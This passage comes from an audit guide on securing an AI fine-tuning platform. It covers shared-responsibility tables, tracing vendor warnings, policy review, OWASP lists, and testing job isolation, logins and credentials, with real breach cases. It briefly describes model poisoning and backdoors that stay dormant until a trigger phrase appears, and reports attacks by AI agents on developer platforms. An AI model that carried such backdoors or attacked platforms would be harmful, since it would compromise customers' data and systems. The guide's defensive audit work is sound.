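The Cloud Security Alliance's cloud matrix typically labels a control "CSP-Owned", "CSC-Owned" (CSC means the cloud customer) or "Shared". The Alliance's *Introductory Guidance to CCM* (2026) adds that ownership varies by service, so providers should give their customers guidance specific to each service. An auditor should therefore start with the published labels, then use P's contracts and system settings as the evidence of who owns each control.

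"Shared" is the least informative ownership label. In *Question about SSRM Control Ownership*, Morozumi (2022) asked on the Alliance's forum why the provider and the customer share accountability for such a control, since accountability seemed to remain with the customer. Erik Johnson, a research analyst at the Alliance, replied that it depends on "accountable to whom". A cloud provider is accountable to its customers under their contracts, while the customer is accountable to its own customers and stakeholders for the provider it chose.

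Likewise, if a fault in P's training code damages the claims assistant, the software company answers to the insurers and P answers to the software company. A responsibility table is more useful if it lists the company that performs each duty separately from the company that answers for it.

The label also leaves unclear who should act. Under MDS-08, the Cloud Security Alliance gives model providers, platform providers and application providers the same wording on comparing checksums at least annually or whenever a model changes hands. Under MDS-09, all three share the task of verifying signatures with infrastructure providers. Any of these companies could assume that another had made the check. The remedy is to divide each shared duty into tasks that are each carried out by one company.

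Some companies also have two positions in the chain. The *Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) has separate operating models for AI software, AI platforms and infrastructure, each sold as a service. P buys infrastructure and sells an AI platform, so it takes on duties that the cloud company leaves to it and leaves some duties to its own customers.

The matrix may need more than its five roles. *Shared responsibility for… AI?*, a draft from the security-certification organisation HITRUST, lists data brokers and data scientists among the contributors to an AI system. If the software company hired a contractor to correct its 20,000 examples, the contractor could alter the training data without appearing in P's records.

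### A responsibility table for Platform P

The example division below would suit P's service, but another platform could reasonably assign some tasks differently. The last column marks the duties that each company may leave to the other.

| Duty | Who performs it | Who answers for it | Proof | Does each assume the other acts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-model integrity | The maker publishes a hash or signature. P checks its copy on arrival and before loading. | P, to its customers. The maker of Model B, to P. | P's log of checks, and one check that the auditor repeats | Yes. P assumes the maker scanned the files, and the maker assumes P will. |
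| Customer data | The customer selects and checks the examples. P protects them from upload to deletion. | The customer for the content, P for its protection | The customer's approval of the dataset, and P's access and deletion records | Yes. The customer mistakes P's format check for a search for harmful examples. |
| Training code | P writes, reviews and updates it. | P, to its customers | Review records and change history | No, but both companies' auditors may leave it out. |
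| Job isolation | P separates its customers' jobs. The cloud company separates P from its other customers. | P, to its customers. The cloud company, to P. | Network and storage settings, and an attempt to read another tenant's file | Yes. P relies on the cloud's default settings, which treat all of P's machines as one customer's. |
| Secrets | P protects the credentials that jobs use. Customers protect their own API keys. | Each company for the credentials it holds | Settings of P's secrets manager, and a list of keys by age | No, if the contract covers leaked keys. |
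| Logs | P records jobs and access. The cloud company records infrastructure activity that P has chosen to log. Customers review their own users' jobs. | P for complete records, customers for reviewing their users | Retention settings, and a sample of jobs found in the logs | Yes. P doesn't know which employees should submit jobs, and the customer never looks. |
| Output checkpoints | P stores them, restricts access and deletes them on the agreed date. | P, to the customer | Storage permissions and deletion records | No, if the contract sets the date. |
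| Incident notice | The maker and the cloud company tell P. P tells its customers, and they tell theirs. | Each company, to its own customers | Notices with timestamps, and tested contact details | Yes. P expects customers to follow the maker's announcements, and they wait for P. |

P can reduce some of these misunderstandings with little effort. Its preprocessing service rejects broken records but can't check whether a reply to an insurance claim is correct. If the upload page displays "Validation passed", a customer could easily think someone has checked for planted examples. "Format check passed; content not reviewed" would be clearer.

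Job isolation may need a longer discussion, because software makers and their users don't always agree on who is responsible for it. For example, the developers of Ray, a framework for running work across many machines, and security researchers have publicly disagreed about who must isolate a cluster. P's table should name the team that isolates jobs.

Suppose 31 of P's 40 fine-tuning customers accepted its standard contract and nine negotiated changes. The auditor should read the standard contract and all nine negotiated ones, because P's lawyers may have accepted a duty that its engineers don't know about. To test the table, the auditor can then ask five customers and the cloud company to fill in the "who performs it" column without seeing P's answers. If P and a customer each say the other performs the same duty, the auditor has found a gap.

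If P's table conflicts with a contract, the auditor should follow the contract, since a customer can't enforce an internal spreadsheet. The auditor should also check the table's date, because the Cloud Security Alliance expects a platform provider to review its responsibility documents at least annually and after major changes, such as adding a model. If P started selling Model B in March but last edited the table the previous November, the auditor has a finding under STA-06, the control on reviewing these documents.

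### How three commercial services divide the same work

Large fine-tuning services publish their own divisions of responsibility, which an auditor can compare with P's. The table summarises the terms and documentation of three services for proprietary models as they stood in 2025. Providers revise these pages often, so an auditor should save a dated copy of the version that applied during the audit period.

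| Service | Who can see customers' data | Who holds the weights | What the customer configures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon undertakes not to share prompts or training data with model makers, or to train base models on them. | Amazon, in accounts that the model makers can't enter | A storage location, permissions for the training job and, optionally, an encryption key and a private network |
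| Azure OpenAI, from Microsoft | Microsoft undertakes not to give the data to OpenAI. Its staff may review prompts and answers that its abuse checks flag, unless the customer has an exemption. | Microsoft | User roles, network restrictions, deletion of old files and, optionally, an encryption key |
| Vertex AI, from Google | Google undertakes not to train its models on customers' data without permission. | Google, which keeps each customer's adapter separate from the base model | A storage location, permissions and, optionally, an encryption key |

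These promises are good evidence of how a company has defined its responsibilities, but weak evidence of what its staff do. Customers of all three services can't download the tuned weights of a proprietary model, so they have to rely on the provider to protect and delete them, as P's customers do with Model B.

The customer's responsibility for logging is easy to overlook. Bedrock did not record prompts and answers until the customer switched logging on. Azure's resource logs and most of Google's data-access logs also required the customer to act. A customer who learned this only after an incident would have little evidence to investigate. P's auditor should find out which logs P leaves off by default and where P tells customers about it.

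P can't simply copy these companies' assurances. When a customer tunes one of Google's Gemini models, Google is the model provider, the platform and the infrastructure provider, so most coordination happens inside one company. P has to get the same cooperation by contract. If P tells customers that the maker of Model B can't see their data, the auditor can check whether any of the maker's employees have support accounts on P's systems.

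### Testing whether warnings arrive

The best test of communication is to trace a real warning through every company that should have acted on it. The auditor should choose the warning, preferably from the model maker's list of releases and security notices, because P would naturally offer one it had handled well.

Suppose the maker of Model B finds that version 2.1 lost some of its safety training and releases version 2.2. An adapter trained on one version may behave differently on the other, so customers need to retest their adapters. The auditor collects these records from the maker, P and one affected customer:

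| Time (UTC), May 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 May, 09:10 | The maker emails P's security contact | The maker's copy and P's mail log |
| 6 May, 14:30 | P's engineer opens a ticket | P's ticket system |
| 7 May, 11:00 | P stops using version 2.1 for new jobs | Deployment log |
| 15 May, 16:00 | P emails the affected customers | P's mail log and the customer's copy |
| 18 May, 10:20 | The customer opens a ticket | The customer's ticket system |
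| 22 May, 17:00 | The customer finishes retesting its adapter | Test record |

No one at P acted on the email for more than 53 hours. If P's contract requires it to give notice within 72 hours of receiving a warning, P missed the deadline by more than eight days. P ran just over three training jobs a day on average, so about ten jobs probably started between the email and the fix, some of them on the faulty version.

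The auditor should also ask which version P used with the customer's existing adapter between 7 and 15 May. If P attached the adapter to version 2.2 straight away, the customer's application ran an untested combination for eight days. If P left it on version 2.1, the customer was using a model with a known fault and had no warning. P may have had good reasons for either choice, but the customer needed to know which one P had made.

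A trace like this depends on accurate clocks. The Cloud Security Alliance covers clock synchronisation in a separate control, LOG-06. The auditor should confirm that all three companies' records use the same time zone. The auditor also needs to read the notice, because a message such as "We have updated Model B" would have reached the customer without any instruction to retest.

The auditor has to trace warnings about Model A differently because its maker has no reason to email P. The auditor can compare the date of a public notice with the date when someone at P first recorded it. If P has no record, probably nobody was watching the maker's page. Warnings also have to get from customers to model makers, so it is worth tracing a customer's complaint about strange model output from P's support desk to the maker of Model B.

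The Cloud Security Alliance encourages model providers to set requirements for notifying customers of model changes, open channels for vulnerability notices and share emergency contacts. An auditor can use this advice to judge whether P's contract for Model B requires enough. The Alliance also has a check, under AIS-07, on how the cloud company tells customers about vulnerabilities in shared services, so a notice about the machines P rents would be another good one to trace.

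Tracing one notice can reveal a failure, but one successful trace doesn't establish that P handles every notice properly. If there were several notices during the year, the auditor should trace more than one, including at least one that arrived on a weekend or holiday.

If there were no real incidents, the auditor can observe a tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through an imaginary one. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends including vendors and service providers in tests of incident plans when an AI system depends on them (control SEF-04). It also suggests that platform providers simulate manipulated deployment files and compromised pipeline software.

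In one suitable exercise for P, an engineer discovers that somebody replaced the stored copy of Model A nine days ago. About 30 jobs have run since. Staff must work out which jobs loaded the altered copy, decide whether to withdraw the resulting adapters, and find the right contact at each affected customer. The cloud company must preserve its access logs before they expire, and the software company must decide what to tell the insurers. The observer should record when each decision was made, who made it and what information was missing.

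A tabletop exercise is a poor test of whether people can be reached on a Saturday night, because participants know about the exercise and answer their phones. P can partly make up for this by sending a short test message to the security contacts of all 40 customers and asking for a reply within two working days. If three messages bounce and eleven get no reply, P knows which 14 contacts to fix before a real incident.

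### Duties that suppliers leave to their customers

P can't inspect its cloud company's data centres, so it relies on audit reports such as SOC 2. The supplier's controls often work only if its customers also do certain things, which the report lists. Accountants call these duties complementary user entity controls. A typical one is that customers must restrict access to their own storage. Many customers read only the auditor's opinion, so they miss the list.

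The auditor should obtain P's copy of each report and compare the duties it lists with P's own controls. Suppose the cloud company's report lists 22 duties and P's staff have matched 19 of them to something P does. The remaining three could include switching on access logs for the storage that holds training data. Neither the cloud company's auditor nor P's engineers would then regard that gap as their responsibility. The auditor should also test a few of the 19 matched duties that matter most to training, because a completed spreadsheet doesn't show that P performs them.

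Other parts of the report affect how far P can rely on it:

- The services and regions covered. A report on the cloud company's general storage may exclude the graphics processors on which P trains.
- The period. If the report ends in March and P's audit period ends in September, six months have no independent evidence. Suppliers often offer a "bridge letter" stating that nothing important has changed, but this is management's own statement.
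- The exceptions, meaning the tests that the supplier failed. P should have a note of whether each one affects its service.
- The supplier's own suppliers. If the report leaves out their controls, P may need another report.

Under STA-03, the Cloud Security Alliance also tells the auditor to evaluate how a platform provider manages the responsibilities it inherits. An inherited duty still applies to P, so P needs a named employee who reads each new report and follows up on any changes. Having the reports on file is, by itself, poor evidence that this happens.

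P likewise leaves duties to its customers, and the Alliance's guidelines include a check that it explains them clearly (STA-04). P's auditor has no right to inspect the software company, but P holds some of the evidence itself. Its records can show which customers have switched on multi-factor authentication, which have never replaced an API key and how many have opened their job logs. If 26 of the 40 have never looked at their logs, P can still argue that it told them to. The auditor should read the instructions before accepting this, because so many customers may have missed them for the same reason, such as unclear wording.

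### What EU law requires of model makers

Some duties come from law rather than contracts. Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to give documentation to companies that intend to build those models into their own AI systems. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. Providers of models already on the EU market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

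The documentation must explain the model's capabilities and limits well enough for the recipient to meet its own legal obligations. Among other things, it covers acceptable uses, architecture, input and output formats, the technical means needed for integration, and the type and origin of the training data. Model makers may protect their trade secrets. Those that signed the transparency chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice have agreed to answer requests for further necessary information, normally within 14 days.

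The Act has no separate entitlement to documentation for companies that modify a model. The software company would qualify because it builds a model into its claims assistant, not because it fine-tunes one. It is less clear whether P qualifies, since hosting a model for others may not count as building it into a system of P's own. P can avoid the question by requiring the documentation in its contract for Model B.

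There may be no such right for Model A. The Act exempts makers that release their models under a free and open-source licence, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. A maker that publishes its model's weights can still fall outside the exemption if the licence restricts who may use the model or for what purpose. The auditor should read the licence before concluding that the maker is exempt.

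A company that modifies a model heavily enough can become its legal provider. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission set an indicative threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original model. The software company's fine-tuning uses far less than that. If each of its 20,000 examples is about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) long and P's code goes through them three times, the run covers 60 million tokens, while makers typically train large models on trillions.

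None of this obliges a maker to warn P's customers about a security flaw. The Act does require makers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, but those reports go to the authorities. P therefore needs a notice clause in its contract for Model B and someone whose job includes checking for announcements about Model A.

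## Reviewing the written policies, their approval and their upkeep

Once the auditor knows which duties belong to P, they read P's written instructions for carrying them out. Three of the MDS-01 checks rely mostly on documents: the policy review, the best-practices review and the check on regular reviews and updates. If the auditor does these checks carelessly, a company could pass them with a signed, recently dated PDF.

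### What the documents have to cover

P may keep its rules in a general software policy, several procedures and the wiki pages its engineers follow; it doesn't need a single "training pipeline security policy". The auditor lists these documents and matches them to the five aspects in the Cloud Security Alliance's text, all of which apply to P. The Alliance names the aspects but doesn't describe adequate content, so the questions below are only one way to judge the content.

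| Aspect | What P's documents should settle | Example of a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Data preprocessing | What P checks in an uploaded file, what happens to records that fail, and who may change the rules | The procedure states only that P "validates all data" |
| Training orchestration | Who may start, change or stop a job, including by hand | The procedure describes a scheduler that P no longer uses |
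| Integration | How P matches an adapter to the right model version and customer, and who may reverse a release | Engineers know the steps, but nobody wrote them down |
| Datasets and pre-trained models | Which sources P accepts, who admits a new model, and when P deletes or withdraws something | The rules cover customers' data but not Model A |
| Security of the codebase | Which repositories hold training code, who reviews changes, and how urgent fixes work | The software policy exempts "research code", and the training code began as research |

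Gaps between two documents are easy to miss. For example, P's data-protection policy might cover customers' files and its software policy might cover code, but neither might mention the stored weights of Model A, which are not customer data or code.

The auditor also has to judge whether anyone could test the rules. Suppose P's policy contains this sentence: "We regularly review access to training jobs in line with best practice." It names no person, interval or record, so almost any behaviour would satisfy it. A testable version might read:

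"In the first week of January, April, July and October, the scheduler's owner exports the list of people who can start, change or stop training jobs. Each person's manager confirms within five working days that the person still needs this access. The owner then removes any unconfirmed access and files the list and the replies."

The auditor can now expect four lists for the year, pick one, and check whether the people who should have lost access did.

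P takes a risk by writing so precisely. If the owner skips the July review, the auditor has a finding, even though MDS-01 doesn't require quarterly reviews, whereas the vague sentence would not have exposed the lapse. If auditors penalised only broken commitments, companies would have a reason to avoid making any. The vague sentence therefore deserves its own finding, and the control supports one because it requires the company to "define" its procedures as well as implement them.

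A rule can be testable and still be poor. "Every five years" is as easy to test as "every quarter", so the auditor also needs an outside standard for what is good enough.

### What counts as formal approval

The Cloud Security Alliance expects the policies to be formally approved but doesn't define formal approval under MDS-01. Under AIS-01, its control on application security policies, it gives management sign-off and board minutes as examples of evidence. A workable test for MDS-01 is whether a named person with the authority to approve the policies did so on a known date, and whether P's staff use the approved version.

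P's own rules determine who may approve a policy. The auditor should check that the approver held the required post on the date of approval and was not the policy's author.

The approval date matters because approval isn't retroactive. Suppose P's head of security signed version 3.5 of the training procedure on 9 June 2026. If engineers had been following that version since early March, they worked from an unapproved procedure for about three months.

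To check that engineers use the approved version, the auditor can ask one of them to open the procedure they follow, then compare it with the signed copy. P's engineers might use a wiki page that colleagues have edited 11 times since 9 June. Ten of those edits could be spelling corrections, but if the other removed the need for a second person to approve jobs started by hand, the head of security never approved the rule now in force.

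Some companies keep their policies in a code repository, where a manager approves a particular version. This can be better evidence than a signature, because the system records the approver's name, the time and the exact text together. But the repository's settings have to stop authors from approving their own changes, and someone who is allowed to approve code may not have the authority to approve policy.

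Under AIS-01, the auditor also looks for evidence that staff received instruction on the policy, such as training attendance or internal memos. MDS-01 has no such step, but the same check is worth making there, because approval of a procedure means very little if the engineer can't find it.

### Which "OWASP Top 10"?

The "OWASP Top 10" in the best-practices review could mean any of several lists. It most naturally means the web list, because the Alliance refers to an "OWASP LLM Top 10" and an "OWASP AI Top 10" elsewhere in the same guidelines.

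| List | Status in late 2026 | What it covers of training | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web applications | 2025 edition | Nothing specific, though access control, software supply chains and data integrity matter to the systems around training | Harmful training examples, tampered models and the running of training jobs |
| Large language model applications | 2026 edition, published in early August | Supply chains, and the poisoning of data and models, including during fine-tuning | Any entry on scheduling jobs or keeping customers' jobs apart |
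| Machine learning | Draft, with entries numbered 2023 | Data poisoning, supply chains, and attacks through transfer learning, which adapts a trained model to a new task | Any entry on scheduling jobs or keeping customers' jobs apart |

The OWASP Top 10 for web applications is a weak test even of P's upload page. OWASP calls the list "the bare minimum" for testing and recommends its Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS) instead, because it designed the ASVS to be verifiable. OWASP also discourages claims of full Top 10 coverage, since most forms of testing can't cover some entries, such as insecure design. If P's policy promises "full OWASP Top 10 compliance", the auditor should ask what P means.

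P may offer a penetration test, in which hired testers attack a system to find weaknesses, as proof that it follows the web list. NVISO's *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026), written by a specialist in such tests, advises against commissioning one "according to the Top 10". A standard web application test typically skips the systems that build and release software, although the list's supply-chain category now includes them. A clean report on P's website would therefore be poor evidence that its training code is secure. Stack Overflow's *Making the OWASP top ten in the vibe code era* (2026) reports that the 2025 edition also mentions AI-written code as an awareness item, which is relevant if P's engineers use coding assistants.

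The language model list is a better fit. Its supply-chain entry covers third-party models, datasets and adapters, according to HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*. The poisoning entry includes backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that stay dormant until a trigger phrase appears, so testing a model's behaviour gives only weak assurance. Fixing a poisoned model means rechecking the data, retraining the model or replacing it, because it can't simply be patched.

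An entry's rank on this list is a poor guide to P's priorities. As Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains, a vote among practitioners made up three-quarters of the ranking, and 6,639 classified incidents from language model applications of every kind made up the rest. Poisoning fell from fourth place to fifth, but a company that fine-tunes models for 40 customers has more reason to worry about it than most. Invicti also reports that an appendix maps all ten risks to other frameworks, including the AI Controls Matrix. An auditor could use the appendix to find related controls, after checking which version of the matrix it uses.

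Version 1.1 of the Alliance's guidelines predates this edition of the list. If P's audit period ran from October 2025 to September 2026, the previous edition was current for about ten of the twelve months. The choice of edition makes little difference to training, because the 2025 edition also had entries on supply chains and on data and model poisoning. The auditor should still record which edition the audit used.

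Going by its title, the machine learning list is the closest match to a training pipeline. *OWASP ML Security Top 10*, in the framework mappings of the financial technology foundation FINOS, includes the list's entries on training. An auditor can take ideas from the list, but OWASP still describes it as a draft that it modifies frequently, so P could fairly object to a finding based only on it.

### Fuller yardsticks, and why to agree on one early

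Several longer documents cover training better than any of the top tens, but they differ in how settled they are.

- ETSI, a European standards body, has a finished standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also known as EN 304 223. Cyber Compliance Watch's *ETSI EN 304 223* counts 13 principles, across five phases from design to end of life. According to ETSI's *A world first* (2026), the minimum requirements are for everyone in the AI supply chain, which suits a company like P that neither makes the models nor uses them.
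- SP 800-218A, from the US standards agency NIST, is also final. Published in July 2024, it adds practices for generative AI to NIST's general framework for secure software development. A mapping between this profile and NIST's main catalogue of security controls was still pending when NIST (2025) updated its page for AI developers in January 2026.
- NIST's AI control overlays, which are selections from that catalogue adapted to AI, are unfinished. Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025) reported that each overlay would address risks to training. In August 2026 the latest overlay text on the project page was still a discussion draft from January, and NIST had written it for predictive AI, whereas P fine-tunes models that write text.
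- The OWASP AI Exchange is a free online guide that its contributors keep revising. The part on development-time threats includes the security of training data, test data, model parameters and technical documentation. The text can change during an audit, so the auditor should save a dated copy.
- RAND, a US research institute, has a guide to AI security across the life cycle. It is advice, since RAND does not set standards.

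For P, a reasonable choice would be the ETSI standard for the pipeline as a whole, SP 800-218A for the training code, and the ASVS for the upload page and API. The AI Exchange could help the auditor think of questions.

The auditor and P should agree on which practices count as "security best practices" before testing starts, because the phrase has no fixed meaning. If the choice were made after seeing the evidence, the auditor could pick a document P fails or P could propose one it passes, and P's customers would learn little from either result. Agreeing early also gives P time to explain where it does something different that works equally well. MDS-01 calls for alignment, so a missing measure isn't automatically a finding.

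Seeking P's agreement on the standard shouldn't give P a veto over it. If P insists on the web list alone, the auditor can choose a fuller standard and record P's objection. The planning note should give the title, edition and relevant parts of each document, and the date of the decision. If the auditor chooses a standard that appeared late in the audit period, it should apply to P only from a fair date.

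### Telling a real review from a changed date

MDS-01 sets no interval for reviews, so the auditor can use the one in AIS-01, which requires a review of application security policies at least annually and after significant changes. If P's own policy requires a review every six months, the auditor should hold P to that interval.

The Alliance's suggested evidence for AIS-01 includes version histories and modification dates. A modification date is weak evidence by itself, since anyone can change it by opening and saving the file. The auditor should compare the text of successive versions. If only the date and version number differ, P may have skipped the review, or it may have reviewed the text and found no reason to change it. Notes from the review can show which happened if they record who took part, what they considered and why they left the text alone. Without notes, the auditor can ask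 the reviewers what they discussed, but should treat their memories as weaker evidence.

Where the text did change, the auditor looks for the reason behind each change, such as a new threat, an incident or a change to the platform. The auditor also lists events that should have prompted a review, using incident tickets, release notes, suppliers' warnings and public security news. The auditor makes this list before opening P's version history, because starting with the history would limit the auditor to the events that P noticed.

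Suppose P approved version 3.4 of its training procedure in November 2025 and version 3.5 the following June, and that the auditor's list has four events:

| Event in 2026 | What P's records show | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| February: P moves its training jobs to a new scheduler | Version 3.5 still describes the old one | Finding. The June review missed a major platform change. |
| May: a warning about Model B waits 53 hours for a reply | Version 3.5 names a deputy to watch the security mailbox | A real update, with a clear cause |
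| August: an engineer switches off the hash check for three weeks | An incident ticket proposes a new rule, due in October | No finding yet on the review. The auditor notes the due date. |
| August: OWASP publishes its new list for language model applications | Notes of a meeting on 2 September compare the list with P's procedure and explain why no change is necessary | A real review, although the text stayed the same |

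The February event is the most serious for this check. P reviewed the procedure in June, changed the text and had it signed, but nobody noticed that it described software P had stopped using four months earlier. An auditor who looked only for a recent date would have passed the procedure.

For the May update, the auditor should also check the mailbox settings to see whether the deputy actually receives the warnings, because the control covers technical measures as well as documents. If P changed the procedure in June but never gave the deputy access, the next warning could wait just as long.

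## Testing how training jobs are orchestrated

In the implementation check, the auditor tests whether training jobs run as P's procedures require. The Cloud Security Alliance leaves the auditor to choose which settings to inspect, though related controls supply some of the detail. For example, AIS-08 covers monitoring, runtime protection and key rotation for APIs, and under LOG-09 the auditor samples the records that jobs leave in the logs.

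Suppose that the scheduler P adopted in February runs every job in a container on Kubernetes, and that P uses Ray to spread larger jobs over several machines. The auditor can learn a lot by following a single test job through the service. P sets up two test customers, and the auditor uploads harmless data for both, then tries to reach one customer's job with the other's credentials. The auditor needs written permission for this from both P and the cloud company, and should never touch a real customer's files.

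The auditor then compares the test job's records with those of past jobs, because staff may take unusual care over a job they know an auditor is watching.

### Eight places to look

The table follows the job from submission to the model that answers the customer's requests.

| Hop | Setting or record to inspect | Expected state | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submission | API settings, log of rejected requests | The API accepts only the options on P's form, and only the sender's own files | A request with an extra field, such as a different container image, starts a job |
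| Authentication | Login settings of the API, the scheduler and every Ray cluster | Each interface refuses requests without valid credentials and records who sent the others | An internal interface answers without a login |
| Scheduling | List of people and programs that can start or change jobs | A few named engineers and P's admission software | Jobs with no customer, or jobs from a shared "admin" account |
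| Credential issue | Permissions of the job's identity, with issue and expiry times | The job can read one dataset and one base model, write to one folder, and do nothing after it ends | All jobs use the same identity |
| Execution | Record of which job ran on which machine, container settings, software versions | One customer per machine at a time, or a boundary that P has tested | Containers with administrator rights over the machine |
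| Logging | The full trail of one job | Every hop leaves an entry with the same job number, in storage that P's operators can't alter | Missing entries, or a job that can delete its own |
| Checkpoint | Folder permissions and access log | The job can write, and only the customer and the serving software can read | Other jobs or most engineers can open old checkpoints |
| Handover to serving | Model registry, release record | The entry names the customer, the job and the exact version of the base model | One customer's key gets answers from another customer's adapter |

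The auditor should read these settings on the running system. The files in P's code repository record what the engineers intended, but somebody may have since changed the running system by hand. An export that P's staff prepared in advance is weaker evidence than one the auditor watches them make.

Job submission usually gets less care than it should. The form where P's customers choose their settings is only a web page that sends a request to the API. If the API accepts fields that the form doesn't display, customers have more options than P thinks. The auditor can add an undocumented field to a test request and see whether the API rejects it. The auditor can then use the second test customer's account to request the first one's job by its number. The API should reject this request even though the second customer's credentials are valid.

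### Interfaces that accept jobs without a login

Ray's developers designed it for trusted networks. For most of its history it had no login of its own, so anyone who could reach its dashboard or job service could run code on the whole cluster.

In March 2024, researchers at the security company Oligo described ShadowRay, a campaign against thousands of Ray servers open to the internet. The attackers mined cryptocurrency on the servers and stole secrets and data from live AI workloads. Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) reported in *ShadowRay 2.0* that different attackers were using the same weakness in November 2025. Oligo's scans at that time found more than 200,000 exposed servers, some of which were decoys.

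Ray's maintainers never accepted that the missing login was a flaw. Ray's *Security* guidance states that "Security and isolation must be enforced outside of the Ray Cluster" and makes platform providers responsible for providing a controlled network. But MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attack methods, records ShadowRay as the exploitation of a numbered vulnerability. The number of exposed servers suggests that many operators never read the guidance or ignored it.

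P is responsible on either view, so the auditor doesn't have to take sides. If isolation is the operator's duty, P needs evidence that it isolated its clusters. P's vulnerability scanner may have reported the weakness when no upgrade would remove it, and an engineer may have closed the ticket as "disputed". The auditor should ask for that ticket and for the firewall rule that justified closing it.

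*Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) announced that Ray, which Anyscale develops, can now require every request to include a shared secret, called a token. Ray has used tokens by default on local clusters since version 2.59 and on all clusters since 2.61, but operators can still switch them off. On earlier versions that support tokens, P has to switch them on for its training clusters.

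When an operator starts a cluster's main machine by hand and no token is available, Ray can start without requiring a login and only write a warning to its log. If the operator has explicitly required tokens, Ray stops with an error instead. The auditor should therefore check that every cluster explicitly requires tokens, then send a job without one. According to Ray's instructions, the correct response is a "401 Unauthorized" error.

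Token authentication has weaknesses even when a cluster passes this test. Everyone who uses a cluster shares one token, which never expires, and Ray stores it as readable text by default. A stolen token could work for as long as the cluster runs, and nobody can tell from the log which engineer used it. Ray's maintainers describe tokens as an addition to network isolation. P still needs a separate login for each engineer at the scheduler.

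A login can also fail without anyone noticing. In March 2026, a researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, put a dashboard for running AI agents behind a Google login. METR (2026) found that a fault in the dashboard's code had disabled the login, which left the dashboard open to the internet for several days. Attackers took an API key and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR believes they got no sensitive information.

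That dashboard did not train models, but P's control software could easily have the same fault. Someone who only read the settings would probably have seen a login and moved on, but a request without credentials would have exposed the problem. The auditor can also ask P to disconnect the login service in a test environment, after which the interface should refuse everybody.

P may also have interfaces that its inventory omits, so the auditor needs a scan from outside P's network. The old scheduler is an obvious candidate, since P stopped using it in February but an engineer may have left it running. Such exposure is common. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 AI endpoints on the open internet, of which 2 percent had a login at the web-server level. Some of the others may have been protected in another way, so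 the share with any protection may be higher.

Attackers can exploit an interface even if it is exposed only briefly. McCarthy and Ramati (2026), in *Agentic Attacks*, linked nine incidents at AI developer platforms in a single month to attacks by AI agents. The auditor should ask how and how soon P would learn of a newly opened interface. A quarterly scan would have missed METR's dashboard. Ideally, the platform makes it difficult to expose an interface by mistake. Red Hat does this in one of its products by automatically applying network isolation and a login to every Ray cluster.

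### What a job's credentials can open

A training job needs credentials to read its data and save its result. Ideally, P's software creates credentials for that job alone and revokes them when the job ends. Many platforms instead run every job under one powerful identity because it is simpler, which causes no problems until somebody misuses a job.

In November 2024, researchers at Palo Alto Networks described this problem in Vertex AI, Google's managed service. A user with permission to run custom training jobs could obtain the rights of the service's identity and so read storage and databases across the customer's entire project. Google has since fixed the issue. These rights did not extend to other Google customers, but P may keep all 40 of its fine-tuning customers in one project, where the same mistake would expose all of them.

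The next year, researchers at Aqua Security found that several Amazon services, including the SageMaker training service, had created default roles with very broad access to storage. P's engineers could have accepted a default like that years ago and never looked at it again.

Role names are poor evidence of what an identity can do. A role called "training-reader" may have gained write access through a group or a later exception. Cloud companies supply tools that calculate an identity's combined permissions, and the auditor should use one on the identity of a real job. The auditor can then check the result by having the test job try to list the contents of the second test customer's folder. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* include allowing only authorised users to start or modify training, so the auditor also needs a list of the engineers who have that right.

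An intrusion at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, shows how far one job's access can reach. In July 2026, a malicious dataset made a data-processing machine run hidden code. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder took control of the underlying machine, collected cloud and cluster credentials from it, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. OpenAI (2026) linked the incident to its own models, which it was evaluating at the time.

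A job's rights matter even if P's customers can't run code on the platform, because an intrusion can begin with data, as the one at Hugging Face did. The auditor should list every credential on a preprocessing machine and find out what each one gives access to. If any of them grants administrator rights over a cluster, the auditor should report this as a finding, whether or not anyone has misused the credential.

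Hugging Face afterwards introduced stricter admission controls, the rules that determine what a cluster can run. The auditor can test P's controls in a test environment by submitting a container configured to run with administrator rights. The cluster should reject it.

### Secrets inside job definitions

A job definition lists the program to run, the files to use and often some environment variables, which are named values that the program reads when it starts. Engineers sometimes put passwords and API keys in these variables for convenience. Anyone who can read the definition can then read these secrets, and copies may end up in logs and crash reports.

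Fireworks AI, which runs a platform much like P's, discovered on 6 October 2026 that an intruder had used its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) explains that the intruder accessed environment variables of evaluation jobs, including API keys and tokens that customers had stored as secrets. Fireworks first reported no evidence of access to customers' datasets or models. A month later, it disclosed that the intruder had also accessed datasets and unfinished model weights for a limited number of accounts. Fireworks has not revealed how the intruder got the first credentials.

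The keys that customers give a platform can also open systems outside it. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had issued Fireworks a key to a store of records from its coding agents. Cursor later distributed a tampered software extension for about 11 hours, and it traced that incident to credentials in those records. P's auditor should therefore ask for a list of the customer-owned keys that P holds and what each one opens.

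Job definitions should refer to secrets rather than contain them, and each job should fetch its secrets from a secrets manager when it starts. The auditor can search all 1,200 definitions for text that looks like a key, which takes a computer only minutes. For a stronger test, the auditor stores a worthless but recognisable password for the test customer, runs a job that uses it, makes the job crash, and searches P's job records, logs and error reports for the password. If it appears in any of them, real customers' secrets probably do too.

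Fireworks suffered a second intrusion on 24 October. Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that attackers went through another cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines, reached Fireworks' development machines, and ran an unauthorised workload that affected more customer data. An audit limited to production systems could have missed this route. P's auditor should log in to a development machine with an ordinary engineer's rights and try to read the test customer's dataset in production.

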